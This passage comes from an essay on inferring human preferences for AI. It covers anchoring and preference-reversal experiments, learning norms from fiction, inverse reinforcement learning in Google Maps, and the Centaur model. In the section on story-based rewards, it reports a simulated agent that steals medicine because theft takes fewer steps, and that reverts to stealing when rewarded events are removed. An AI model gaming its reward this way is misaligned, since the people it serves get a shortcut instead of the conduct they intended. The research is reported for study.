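Players agreed most strongly on saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Nearly half a million players reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these factors reversed any preference, and their effects on the strength of preferences were small.

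Countries differed more. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women. The clusters broadly match an established map of cultural values. This suggests that they are real and not just a product of the clustering method, which would divide almost any set of countries into groups.

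Awad told MIT News that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon", but that the degree varied. This agreement helps a machine make a reasonable first guess about a stranger's preferences. It helps less when those preferences conflict, as when a car must choose between two children and three pensioners. Even if people agree that saving the young and saving more people both matter, the choice depends on how much each matters, and the clusters differ on this.

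The averages also have hidden context. A gap of 49 points means players spared the young in roughly three cases out of four. Perhaps everyone does so three times in four, or perhaps half the players always do and the other half ignore age. Each session included two dilemmas about age, so the data could help distinguish these possibilities. If we ignore the other features, players would spare the young both times in 56 per cent of sessions in the first case and 62.5 per cent in the second.

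Awad and colleagues warn that their players chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They also point out that the game showed every outcome as certain, and that people's preferences may change once self-driving cars start killing real people.

### One person over many years

If people's preferences change, pooling decisions across a lifetime has the same problem as pooling them across a population. The three groups in the table could be one person at 20, 40 and 60. Suppose someone drank coffee every morning for 20 years and has drunk tea every morning for the past year. Fitting a noisily rational model to the whole period would give coffee a utility log(20), or about 3 units, higher than tea. A machine that relied on this estimate would bring them coffee every day, even though they now prefer tea.

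Records usually have dates, so an observer can give recent choices more weight. But the more heavily it discounts older choices, the fewer it has to learn from, and the harder it becomes to distinguish a lasting change from a passing mood. A person's choices can also change without any change in their preferences. Someone who switches away from coffee because a doctor told them it was raising their blood pressure wanted to be healthy all along and has changed only their belief about coffee.

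An observer might also be able to predict what today's 30-year-olds will want in three decades by looking at what 60-year-olds want now. However, today's 60-year-olds grew up in a different period. Following the same people for 30 years doesn't solve this, because the world changes while they age.

This is a problem of identification, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their year of birth. If people's liking for quiet evenings grows by one unit with every decade of age, we could equally say that it grows by one unit with every calendar decade and is one unit lower for people born a decade later. Both accounts fit any record equally well and make the same predictions as long as everyone ages at the usual rate. Their predictions would differ for someone who took a drug that slowed ageing, and a machine would need the right account to advise that person.

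### Prices that depend on an earlier number

A person whose tastes change slowly still has definite preferences at any one time. But some psychologists think people often have no definite preference until someone asks, and then construct an answer from whatever comes to mind. If so, the order and wording of questions could determine which preferences an observer infers.

The best-known evidence comes from the social security number experiments in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might decide whether they really bought a product. Those with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the rest, depending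 on the product. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. An irrelevant number strongly affected how much they would pay, but they still agreed about which product was better.

In another experiment, 132 students listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The students then named the payment they would need to listen to sounds of various lengths. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. They had just heard the sound, so they couldn't have misjudged what it was like. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, but the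 gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

Auctions didn't remove the effect either. Students in groups of six to eight bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds, starting from either 10 cents or a dollar. Bids converged within each group, but the average payment per sound was 8 cents in the groups that started from 10 cents and 59 cents in those that started from a dollar.

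Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. The first decision picks a point within that range, and people try to be consistent with it afterwards. For example, someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will pay at least $25 for a better one. A person who remembered every earlier choice and kept to it could pass Afriat's test for consistent shopping without having started with a definite value for anything. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, concludes that a historical accident might determine whether a person values an item at $10 or $30.

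### Gambles that people choose but price lower

A second line of evidence comes from asking about the same preference in two ways. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested a result that psychologists had found earlier in the decade, hoping to discredit it. One of their gambles offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a $1 loss otherwise. Another offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a $1.50 loss otherwise. Both are worth about $3.85 on average.

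People often chose the safer gamble from such a pair but set a higher price on the riskier one. Among the cases where they chose the safer gamble, this happened 56 per cent of the time when nothing depended on their answers, and 70 per cent of the time when the experimenters played the gambles for real money. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher, was much rarer, so careless mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the pattern. A common explanation is that naming a price draws people's attention to the size of the prize.

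According to Collins and James (2015), preference reversals survived all the changes of method that Grether and Plott tried. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, later made reversals less common by having people value the gambles in markets. They also found fewer reversals when people revealed their values through choices than when they named prices, both in markets and alone. A machine that learned from choices would therefore often rank such gambles differently from one that learned from prices. More data would reduce each machine's uncertainty without making their rankings agree.

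### How well the effects hold up

Others have had trouble reproducing the effect of arbitrary numbers on prices. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found a very weak effect with common goods and none with lotteries. Zacharias Maniadis and two other economists then reported that they had failed to replicate the experiment with unpleasant sounds. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Both descriptions can be true of a small experiment, because its results may be too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one.

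A meta-analysis by Maniadis and colleagues of 53 studies of buying and selling prices found that starting numbers had a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) covers judgements of every kind, including guesses about facts. It found that high and low starting numbers moved people's answers apart by 0.825 standard deviations, an effect that remains large after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Both reviews found smaller effects when the starting number was random. Their findings differ on whether real money reduces the effect.

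The strong claim that a random number can double or triple what people will pay for ordinary goods therefore looks doubtful. Numbers that seem relevant, such as a recommended price or a previous salary, probably do affect what people ask for and accept. These are also the numbers people see most often outside the laboratory.

Another reply is that the effects are real but people still have stable values beneath them. The original experiments offer some support for this. In one, students priced the unpleasant sound and then ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their starting number affected the price they gave but not where they ranked the sound. Perhaps they knew how unpleasant it was and only had trouble putting a price on it.

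But money can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, students chose between listening to the sound for various lengths of time and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those first asked about one minute of sound would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those first asked about three minutes would listen for up to 162 seconds. The students seem to have had a settled view of which experiences were worse, but not of how much of one was as bad as a given amount of another.

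That distinction matters for Russell's proposal. A machine choosing between two keyboards for its owner needs only the owner's ranking of them. To decide whether the owner should take a longer commute for a higher salary, it needs a rate of exchange between time and money, which the owner may not have.

### When there is nothing to estimate

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $20 to someone, but when asked its value they give answers that vary at random with a standard deviation of $5. The average of 100 independent answers will usually be within a dollar of $20. Now suppose instead that they would find any price from $10 to $30 acceptable, and the first number they hear determines which price they give. Their 100 answers may agree even more closely, but on $12 or on $28, depending on that number. The average would then be a precise estimate of a valuation they didn't have before the first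 question.

One person's answers can't show which case applies, because nobody can hear two different numbers first. Experimenters find out by giving randomly chosen groups different first numbers and comparing their answers. Pooling the answers shows something about individuals that no individual's record could, but only because the experimenters controlled which number each group heard.

A third possibility is still open, that people have a definite value and the starting number biases their answers. A third group in the experiment with the unpleasant sound was given no starting number and asked for about 44 cents, which might be their true value for the sound. But they had also seen a list of possible payments from 5 cents to a dollar, which might have influenced them too. Calling 44 cents their true value assumes that one way of asking is neutral, just as calling a choice a mistake assumes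 a standard of correct choice.

How a machine should handle its uncertainty depends on whether the person has a definite preference. If they do, the machine can keep collecting evidence until the range of possible values is narrow enough. If they are torn between taking a job abroad and staying with an ailing parent, the range may already describe them accurately, and more questions might only push them towards an answer.

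The order of the questions would then matter a great deal. In one experiment, students heard three different sounds, paired with starting numbers of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10. A machine that consults people before it acts, as Russell recommends, would have to choose an opening question, and that question might influence every later answer.

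## What fiction adds and what it distorts

Russell told 80,000 Hours that people learn about one another from novels and that machines could too. A machine that does so can't influence the characters' choices, because the author finished the book before the machine read it. But the author makes those choices, and other people decide which books anyone gets to read. Under the sixth premise, an observer can correct for both.

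Charles Dickens originally ended *Great Expectations* with Pip and Estella parting for good. Another novelist, Edward Bulwer-Lytton, read the proofs and persuaded him to write a happier last chapter, in which they seem likely to stay together. The rest of the book stayed the same, so the new ending is good evidence of what the two novelists thought readers would like, but poor evidence of how people in Pip and Estella's position act.

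Several steps separate a real preference from a fictional choice. Authors form ideas about why people act as they do, and some of those ideas are wrong. They then need choices that keep the plot going, so the hero of a thriller rarely calls the police early in the story. Publishers select which manuscripts to print, and readers decide which books stay in print. Finally, anyone reading the book has to infer the motives that the author left out.

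An observer who wants to know how often people do something would have to model each of these steps. Researchers could measure some of them, for example by comparing published novels with rejected manuscripts or with amateur stories posted online without an editor. The author's understanding of people is the hardest to check, because that would mean comparing the characters' motives with those of real people, the very motives the machine is meant to learn.

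Authors also share some errors, so reading more of them doesn't correct those errors. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) cites several studies that found stories portray female characters as more emotional than male ones and give them less power and agency. A machine that treated characters as representative of people might conclude that women care less about getting their way, and more novels of the same kind would increase its confidence in that conclusion.

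### What novels supply

E. M. Forster wrote in the 1920s that readers can understand a character completely if the novelist wishes, which is never possible with a real person. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma wants her friend Harriet to marry the vicar, Mr Elton. She believes he is in love with Harriet, and she misreads every sign that he isn't until he proposes to Emma herself. Someone who saw only her behaviour might think she wanted him for herself, since she keeps finding reasons to see him. Austen separately shows the reader what Emma wants, what she wrongly believes and how she misreads Mr Elton.

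*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) makes a similar case for fiction as training material. Characters often discover that their assumptions about the world are wrong. They act on emotion, under social pressure and with incomplete information. A novel can follow several people who each misunderstand something important, while biographies often favour one person's view.

The third and fourth premises require this information, and behaviour alone can't provide it. Austen invented it, though, so a machine that studied *Emma* would learn how she thought wants, beliefs and mistakes combine to produce behaviour. That is still useful, because Armstrong hopes to extract this kind of assumption from people and give it to machines, and novels contain a great many worked examples. But if novelists share a mistaken theory of why people err, the machine will learn that theory too. It also needs some reason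 to believe narrators when they say what a character wants.

Novels also show the consequences of a choice, which a shop's sales records leave out. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, builds systems that learn from stories. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), he said that the bad guys in stories tend to get what they deserve, so a machine should be able to learn that some kinds of behaviour end badly. But from 1934 until 1968, Hollywood's Production Code forbade films to create sympathy for crime, and in practice criminals nearly always had to be caught or die. A machine that learned from those films would greatly overestimate a criminal's chance of being caught.

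Fiction is the only part of the record in which anyone has lived for 300 years. The heroine of Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Affair* (1922) has done so by taking an elixir, and is so bored that nothing matters to her. The philosopher Bernard Williams based a well-known argument against immortality on the play. In George Bernard Shaw's *Back to Methuselah* (1921), people who live that long become wise. We can't observe which playwright was right, but the plays give reasons, such as boredom and the time to learn from mistakes, that someone offered a longer life might want to consider.

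### What characters, authors and readers want

Macbeth wants to be king and commits murder to become one. Shakespeare presents the murder as monstrous. Audiences have paid to watch the play for four centuries, although few would want to live under Macbeth. An observer who confused the character's want, the author's judgement and the audience's taste could draw contradictory conclusions about whether people approve of murder.

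In fiction, only the audience makes a real choice, and that choice shows what people like to watch or read. Someone who owns 50 murder mysteries has shown a strong preference for reading about murder, but may never want one to happen. Sales figures are therefore good evidence for a machine that recommends books, but a machine that relied on them to arrange people's lives could make serious mistakes.

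The author's judgement can be harder to find. Humbert Humbert, the narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, describes his abuse of a child as a love affair, and Nabokov expects readers to see through him. William Blake thought John Milton had been on the devil's side in *Paradise Lost* without knowing it. *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to extract the lesson of a story, on the view that such lessons reflect what authors believe about the world. This is reasonable for a fable, but for *Lolita* a model would first have to infer that the author disagrees with the narrator, using prior information about children and about men like Humbert.

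### How many people betray their friends

Suppose one person in 1,000 would betray a friend, and authors are 100 times as likely to write about such a person as about anyone else. Stories would then contain 100 traitors for every 999 loyal friends, so traitors would make up about 9 per cent of the total (100/1,099).

A reader who finds that 9 per cent of fictional friends are traitors can't infer that the real figure is one in 1,000. The fictional figure would also be about 9 per cent if one real person in 100 were a traitor and authors favoured traitors by a factor of ten, or if one in 11 were a traitor and authors wrote about everybody equally. The odds in stories are the odds in life multiplied by the selection factor, and a reader can learn only this product from the stories, however many there are.

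On Science Friday, the presenter objected that a robot that watched television would think life was all about shooting. Riedl replied that learning systems pick out whatever is most common across everything a society produces, which tends to be the values it cherishes. The betrayal example partly supports this, because 91 per cent of the fictional friends are still loyal. But if fiction overrepresented betrayal by a factor of 1,000, most of the friends would be traitors, and the factor for murder in detective novels is surely higher.

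Methods that depend on how rare an action is are more fragile. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, so its program penalises a robot for doing something people almost never do. In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from the far side of a room with 16 babies on the floor. The human data came from simulated people who avoided the quiet babies and comforted the crying ones 95 per cent of the time, and the robot learned to behave similarly. If the program treated anything below 5 per cent as unethical, it would penalise betrayal after observing real people, who betray friends 0.1 per cent of the time, but not after reading stories, where betrayal is more common.

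### What survives the selection

Economists have a similar problem when they interview travellers at bus stops, because they meet too many bus passengers. In the 1970s they worked out that this kind of selection causes only a limited error if people are noisily rational, meaning that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another measures the difference in their value. If fiction overrepresents betrayal by a factor of 100, betrayal looks log(100), or about 4.6 units, more attractive than it is. This error is the same in every case, so comparisons between cases are still correct.

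Suppose one person in 1,000 would betray a friend for a small bribe and four in 1,000 for a large one, but in stories the rates are 9 and 29 per cent. Both story rates are far too high, but the larger bribe multiplies the odds of betrayal by about four in stories, as it does in life. A machine could therefore learn from novels how much more tempting the larger bribe is without knowing the selection factor.

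This depends on writers choosing betrayals in the same way whatever the size of the bribe, and they probably don't. Selling a friend for thirty pieces of silver makes a better story than selling one for a fortune. If betrayals for small bribes were 400 times as likely as loyalty to appear in a story, and betrayals for large ones only 100 times, the rate of betrayal in fiction would be 29 per cent for both. The machine would infer that the size of the bribe doesn't matter.

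Non-fiction can supply the missing factor in some cases. If a survey found that one person in 1,000 had betrayed a friend, dividing the odds in stories by the odds in life would give a factor of 100. But most non-fiction is selected too. Newspapers report betrayals because they are unusual, and court records include only illegal ones that somebody noticed. A survey of randomly chosen people avoids this, provided they answer honestly and agree on what counts as a betrayal. The observer would also need a separate survey for each kind of act, since authors don't exaggerate the frequency of adultery and tax evasion equally.

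The attitudes expressed in a story are less help in estimating how often people do something. Characters may be shocked by a betrayal because betrayal is rare or because they think it is wrong. People disapprove of plenty of common behaviour, such as gossiping about friends, and don't mind rare habits like collecting barbed wire. A character's shock is therefore much better evidence of a *social norm*, a shared expectation about how people should behave, than of how often anyone breaks it.

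### What readers refuse to imagine

Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether fiction teaches us anything about people. Aristotle thought poetry more philosophical than history, because a historian reports what Alcibiades did, while a poet shows what a man like him would probably do. Jerome Stolnitz argued in 1992 that any truths we find in novels are trivial, and that a novel offers no evidence for them. Martha Nussbaum and others think general truths are the wrong kind of knowledge to look for, because novels train readers to notice things about particular people that no general statement captures.

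Experiments haven't settled whether reading fiction makes people better at recognising emotions. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction were better at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, but larger studies failed to reproduce the effect. People who have read more fiction over their lives do tend to score higher, though this may be because people who are interested in others read more novels.

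For a machine that learns by Bayesian updating, both sides may be right. Stolnitz's objection applies to using novels as evidence that a motive is common. But a learner can never discover a motive missing from its list of hypotheses, however much behaviour it sees, and novels are a very good source of hypotheses. Someone who had never heard of deliberately losing at cards to flatter an opponent could watch Alice lose to Bob all evening without suspecting it. A novel can add that motive to the list, and observing real people can then show how likely it is.

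Readers' refusal to accept some moral claims in fiction suggests another way to separate invention from evidence. David Hume noticed in 1757 that readers easily tolerate outdated science in old books, but not moral views they find repugnant. Kendall Walton gave the example of a story whose narrator says a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers who would accept a dragon don't accept that this killing was right, even in the story. They decide instead that the narrator is evil. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that readers could imagine such a world but don't want to, because they suspect the author of recommending its morality for the real one.

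Psychologists have found the same difference between facts and morals. When Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black asked people to imagine invented worlds, morally deviant worlds were harder to imagine than factually unlikely ones. Shen-yi Liao and colleagues found that readers also accept strange morals more easily in a story written like a myth than in one written like a police story.

If authors can change the laws of nature but not the difference between right and wrong, a story's moral assumptions must come largely from its real readers. A machine could therefore disregard the dragons in a fantasy novel but keep the villagers' view that abandoning a child to one is wrong. This supports the sixth premise, but only for norms, and people often want things that they would condemn in a story.

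Fiction is also evidence only about the readers its author had in mind. *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, lists 1,462 plot events. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian et al., 2019) used 900 of them to test a computer program, after removing the 562 that were overtly racist or misogynistic. Readers in 1928 evidently tolerated many of the events that were removed. A machine that learned from old and new books together would need each book's date, and someone would have to specify which period's morality to prioritize.

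### Rewards built from stories

Riedl and Brent Harrison have tried to turn stories directly into reward functions. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) hypothesised that a machine that understood stories could learn a culture's tacit values. Their system, Quixote, takes many short accounts of the same task and groups sentences that mean the same thing into events. It then works out the possible orders of events and joins them into a tree, where each path from root to tip is one version of the story. A simulated character earns a reward for each action that takes it to the next event on a path, and a small penalty for every other action.

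*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) tested a program on a simulated bank robbery. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, wrote 60 stories about a robber called John and a bank teller called Sally. When the program was rewarded only if John left with the money, it had him walk in, open the till, take the money and leave without speaking to anyone. When the reward was built from the stories, the program acted out the kind of robbery the workers had described.

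The people who wrote these stories need not have wanted a bank to be robbed. Any action that advanced the plot, whether John pulled a gun or the police arrested him, earned a reward of 2 points, adjusted for how well the action matched the story. The program therefore learned how people expect a robbery to go, which is neither what John wants nor what the writers approve of. Harrison and Riedl do not claim to have recovered preferences. They say they aimed for behaviour within the range that people find believable, and that this is a different problem from inverse reinforcement learning.

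Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's *Learning from Stories* tests Quixote, a method that bases a program's reward on stories. The program controls a character who has to bring medicine home from a pharmacy. When it is rewarded only for returning with the medicine, it steals it, because that takes fewer steps. The researchers wrote 213 stories themselves, in which the character sees a doctor, withdraws money and pays. With a reward based on these stories, the program did the same. They then showed 83 people pairs of recordings and asked which character behaved more like a human. People chose the Quixote character over the thief in 74 of 108 comparisons, chose the thief in 20, and called the rest a tie. When the alternative was a character modelled on how real players did the task, people chose the Quixote character in 14 of 91 comparisons and the alternative in 42.

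The researchers also removed single events from the tree. This usually made no difference, but when they removed withdrawing money or buying the medicine, the character went back to stealing. The program had learned to collect points for the steps on its list, not to avoid theft. Riedl made the same point in a comment quoted in a LessWrong post about the project, explaining that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after reading and emulating its stories.

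Ordinary storytellers would often leave out the steps that mattered here because, as Harrison and colleagues note, authors skip what seems obvious. A novelist who writes "she stopped at the pharmacy on the way home" expects readers to assume that she paid. A system that gives points only for what authors mention will tend to miss the norms that everyone takes for granted.

*Story Shaping* (2023) gives the designer more control. The designer writes a model story, and the program extracts the important objects, places and actions from it and earns extra reward for reproducing them. This visibly changed how programs behaved without stopping them from completing their tasks. The method is a convenient way for designers to tell a machine what they want, but they have to know what they want before writing the story.

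### Goofus and Gallant

The American children's magazine *Highlights* has run a comic strip since the 1940s about two boys, Gallant, who always behaves properly, and Goofus, who never does. Frazier and colleagues realised that the strip was a ready-made set of labelled examples. They collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of the sentences to tell which boy was acting. The best model identified the boy correctly in 90.8 per cent of the other half.

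Twenty people who judged the same sentences scored 81.8 per cent. The model scored higher, but it had been trained on hundreds of labelled examples from the strip and the people had no such training, so the scores don't show that it is better at judging manners.

The researchers tested the model on *Plotto* and on plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* to find out whether it had learned anything beyond the comic. Five people labelled each event, and the researchers kept only the events on which they largely or entirely agreed, leaving 555 from *Plotto* and 445 from science fiction. In one *Plotto* event, a man deep in debt forges a friend's name. In another, a man tries to prove that a friend accused of a crime is innocent.

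Without further training, the best models scored 74.1 per cent on *Plotto* and 73.1 per cent on science fiction. The published results imply that about 74 per cent of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. On science fiction, always giving the most common label would score about 63 per cent. The models could still partly distinguish the labels in both tests, since their answers correlated with them at 0.34 and 0.43, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After training on some labelled events from each source, the best scores rose to 83.8 and 87.4 per cent.

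The labels also changed meaning between sources. In the comic, a label records whether an editor wanted children to copy the behaviour. For the other two sources, the researchers asked people whether the behaviour would be *surprising* in context, which combines how wrong it is with how rare it is. Forging a friend's signature is both wrong and rare, but people may also be surprised by anonymous generosity and unsurprised by a gangster's cruelty.

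Frazier and colleagues concede that anyone who swapped the labels could use the same method to train a model with the opposite values. The same problem arose with the mirrored account of human behaviour. The comic's text doesn't settle which boy to imitate, so the model has to learn that from the labels. The experiment shows that, given the labels, a model can learn an American children's magazine's idea of good behaviour and apply some of it elsewhere.

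That idea is a norm, and norms can conflict with what people want. A comic strip has to teach children to share because many of them would rather not. A machine that inferred children's preferences from Gallant's behaviour would overestimate how much they want to share.

### Naming the principle

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) had people describe in their own words which social principle each comic upheld or broke, then sorted the answers into 13 categories such as politeness, patience and cleanliness. This gave them 772 labelled comics. A model trained on 617 of these chose the right principle for 32 per cent of the remaining 155, and included it in its top three for 53 per cent. People who read descriptions of 13 of the comics chose the right principle 14 per cent of the time, compared with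 8 per cent for guessing.

The low human score suggests a problem with the labels. If a boy lets someone else go first, he may be showing patience, politeness or respect, and nothing in the picture makes one of these correct. The model did better partly because it could learn the habits of the people who made the categories. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the model was tested on a different mixture of comics, in which always answering "friendliness" would have scored 17 per cent.

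Three years later, several of the same researchers published a larger version, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025). Their model, trained on the same 1,387 sentences, told acceptable behaviour from unacceptable with 94 per cent accuracy. A program that detects whether a text sounds positive or negative reached 62 per cent, so the model must have learned more than the tone of the sentences. The model still had trouble with the case of a boy who says he has broken his father's camera and is sorry, since breaking the camera was wrong and admitting it was right.

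The researchers first asked 150 people to choose principles from a list of 27 for 400 of the comics. The answers varied too much to be good training material, so they had OpenAI's model GPT-4o choose two principles for each comic instead. In a sample of 100 comics, human reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles for 93 per cent and both for 61 per cent. But the reviewers saw GPT-4o's answers before giving their own opinion, and it is easier to accept a reasonable suggestion than to arrive at it independently. A second model, trained on these labels, matched GPT-4o's first choice 53 per cent of the time and one of its two choices 75 per cent of the time. This second model therefore approximates GPT-4o's choices, which people mostly find acceptable, rather than the choices people make themselves.

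Stories for adults have the same difficulty. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected the morals that people and AI models drew from stories in several languages, then had models mark which of ten basic values each moral expressed. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who tested them across many cultures. Google's Gemini found values such as security and achievement much more often than the other annotating model did, whoever had written the moral. Anyone using such counts to measure how much a culture cares about security would have to correct for the annotating model as well as the authors and publishers.

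### Characters as stand-ins for people

A learner can also pick up behaviour that characters show only because the plot requires it. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), researchers gave AI agents decision problems with the same structure but different stories. The agents' choices changed with the story, in much the same way across models, and in two of the three stories the change made them less successful. All three stories were investigations of some kind, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other kinds of story. But it is what we would expect if the models had learned how people behave in particular kinds of story as well as how they behave in general.

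*Character is Destiny* (2024) tests whether AI models can predict important decisions by characters in novels. It warns that characters can behave inconsistently because they follow the author's design, and says that records of real people don't have this problem. But the experiments on prices and gambles suggest that real people are inconsistent too. Characters may well be more consistent than people, since readers complain when a character acts for no reason. If so, a model trained on fiction would overestimate how consistent real people are. *ACTOR* (2026), which builds AI characters from the behaviour of literary ones, cautions that they don't reliably depict real people.

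To test the sixth premise directly, researchers would need a decision that many real people have faced and many novelists have described, such as whether to leave a marriage. They could estimate people's preferences from novels, correct for selection as best they could, and compare the result with surveys and divorce records. If the two agreed, that would be good evidence that the correction works for marriages, but weaker evidence that it works for a 300-year life, for which there are only the novels and plays.

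## Why predicting people is not the same as knowing what they want

A machine might correctly predict that someone will skip the gym tonight and say tomorrow that they should have gone. Those predictions wouldn't establish whether the person would be grateful if the machine cancelled their other plans to make them go. Predicting what people do, predicting what they say or approve of, and knowing what they want are three different things. The largest attempts to learn from human decisions have mostly achieved the first two.

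Christiano thought ordinary progress in AI would probably produce machines that predict people fairly well and match human experts. The question was what else a machine would need to know.

### What Google learned from drivers

The Google Maps study that Rawat and Rust describe is a success in inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the researchers used two weeks of trips by people who had navigation switched on. They treated each stretch of road as a state and each turn as an action, which gave them about 200 million states, and searched for rewards that made the drivers' routes likely. The rewards could depend on travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The largest model also had a separate number for each stretch of road, about 360 million in all.

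The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is in how often the model's route matched the driver's exactly. The older method, which took the fastest route with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8 per cent of car trips worldwide. The new model matched 49.6 per cent, a gain of about 16 per cent. The gain of 24 per cent was for mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of places. The new model predicts drivers' routes better, but the researchers didn't measure whether people were happier with the new routes. Some drivers may also have taken a route because the app suggested it.

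Route choice suits the method unusually well. Drivers tell the app their destination, so their goal is already known, and most choose reasonably well between routes. The best version assumed that drivers consider every possibility for the next ten steps and only the best route after that. Two standard behavioural models came within half a percentage point of it in the nine test cities, so the exact model hardly mattered. Road networks also vary widely around the world. One driver may choose between a short slow road and a long fast one, and another between two equally fast roads with different surfaces. Together, such choices show how much each feature matters.

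Even so, the rewards reflect more than drivers' tastes. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for it that cancelled the penalty. The bonus improved the model's predictions of drivers' routes by compensating for the mistake in the map, but it doesn't show that drivers had a special liking for the road.

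Such corrections may account for a good part of the improvement. In the nine cities, the older method matched 42.7 per cent of car trips. A neural network that used only general features of roads matched 46.3 per cent, and adding a separate number for each road raised this to 50.3 per cent. Slightly more than half of the gain came from these separate numbers, and a road's number might reflect a fine view or a fault in the map. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that "do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

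Giving every road its own number also allows potential shaping, in which an amount added at one step is subtracted at a later one. Suppose the model added a penalty of 5 to every road into a village and subtracted 5 from the penalty on every road out. The two changes would cancel for drivers passing through, and drivers who stopped there would get the same extra penalty whichever way they came, so the predicted routes wouldn't change. The researchers' method favours models with few special numbers and would probably avoid this one, but the drivers' behaviour doesn't rule it out. The change would make it look as if drivers disliked the village, which would matter only to an app that chose where people should go.

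### Ten million choices in the laboratory

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to predict human choices in general. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out in plain English. In a typical task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from the results which pays better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model made by Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

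The researchers tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose data had not been used to train it. The probability it gave to the choices these people made averaged about 64 per cent (geometric mean). Specialised psychological models averaged about 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training about 56 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

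Centaur also predicted people's choices fairly well after some changes to the tasks. In one well-known experiment, people imagine flying spaceships to look for treasure, and another version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur was trained only on the spaceship version, but it gave people's choices in the carpet version 60 per cent probability, compared with 54 for a specialised model. In a task with three slot machines instead of two, the figures were 66 and 38 per cent, where guessing would give 33. Centaur did much worse on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. It gave people's answers only 19 per cent probability, compared with 15 for Llama.

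Centaur can also simulate a participant by taking its own earlier choices as input. In the treasure task, some people repeat whatever earned a reward last time, others plan ahead, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range. It therefore avoids one of the problems with pooling, which is replacing a varied group with an average person who doesn't exist.

Critics have mainly objected to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based on outputs alone could give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't. Binz and colleagues do have some other evidence. Activity inside Centaur predicted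 brain scans of 94 people doing the treasure task better than activity inside Llama did. Centaur also predicted human players of economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but artificial players with only 35 per cent. However, that result reflects what it learned from human data, and a similar model trained on artificial players might predict those instead.

Centaur doesn't separate people's goals from their mistakes, and for learning what people want, that matters more than whether it thinks. If most people in an experiment chose the slot machine that pays less, Centaur would predict that choice without marking it as an error. The psychologists would call it an error because they had asked people to win as much as they could.

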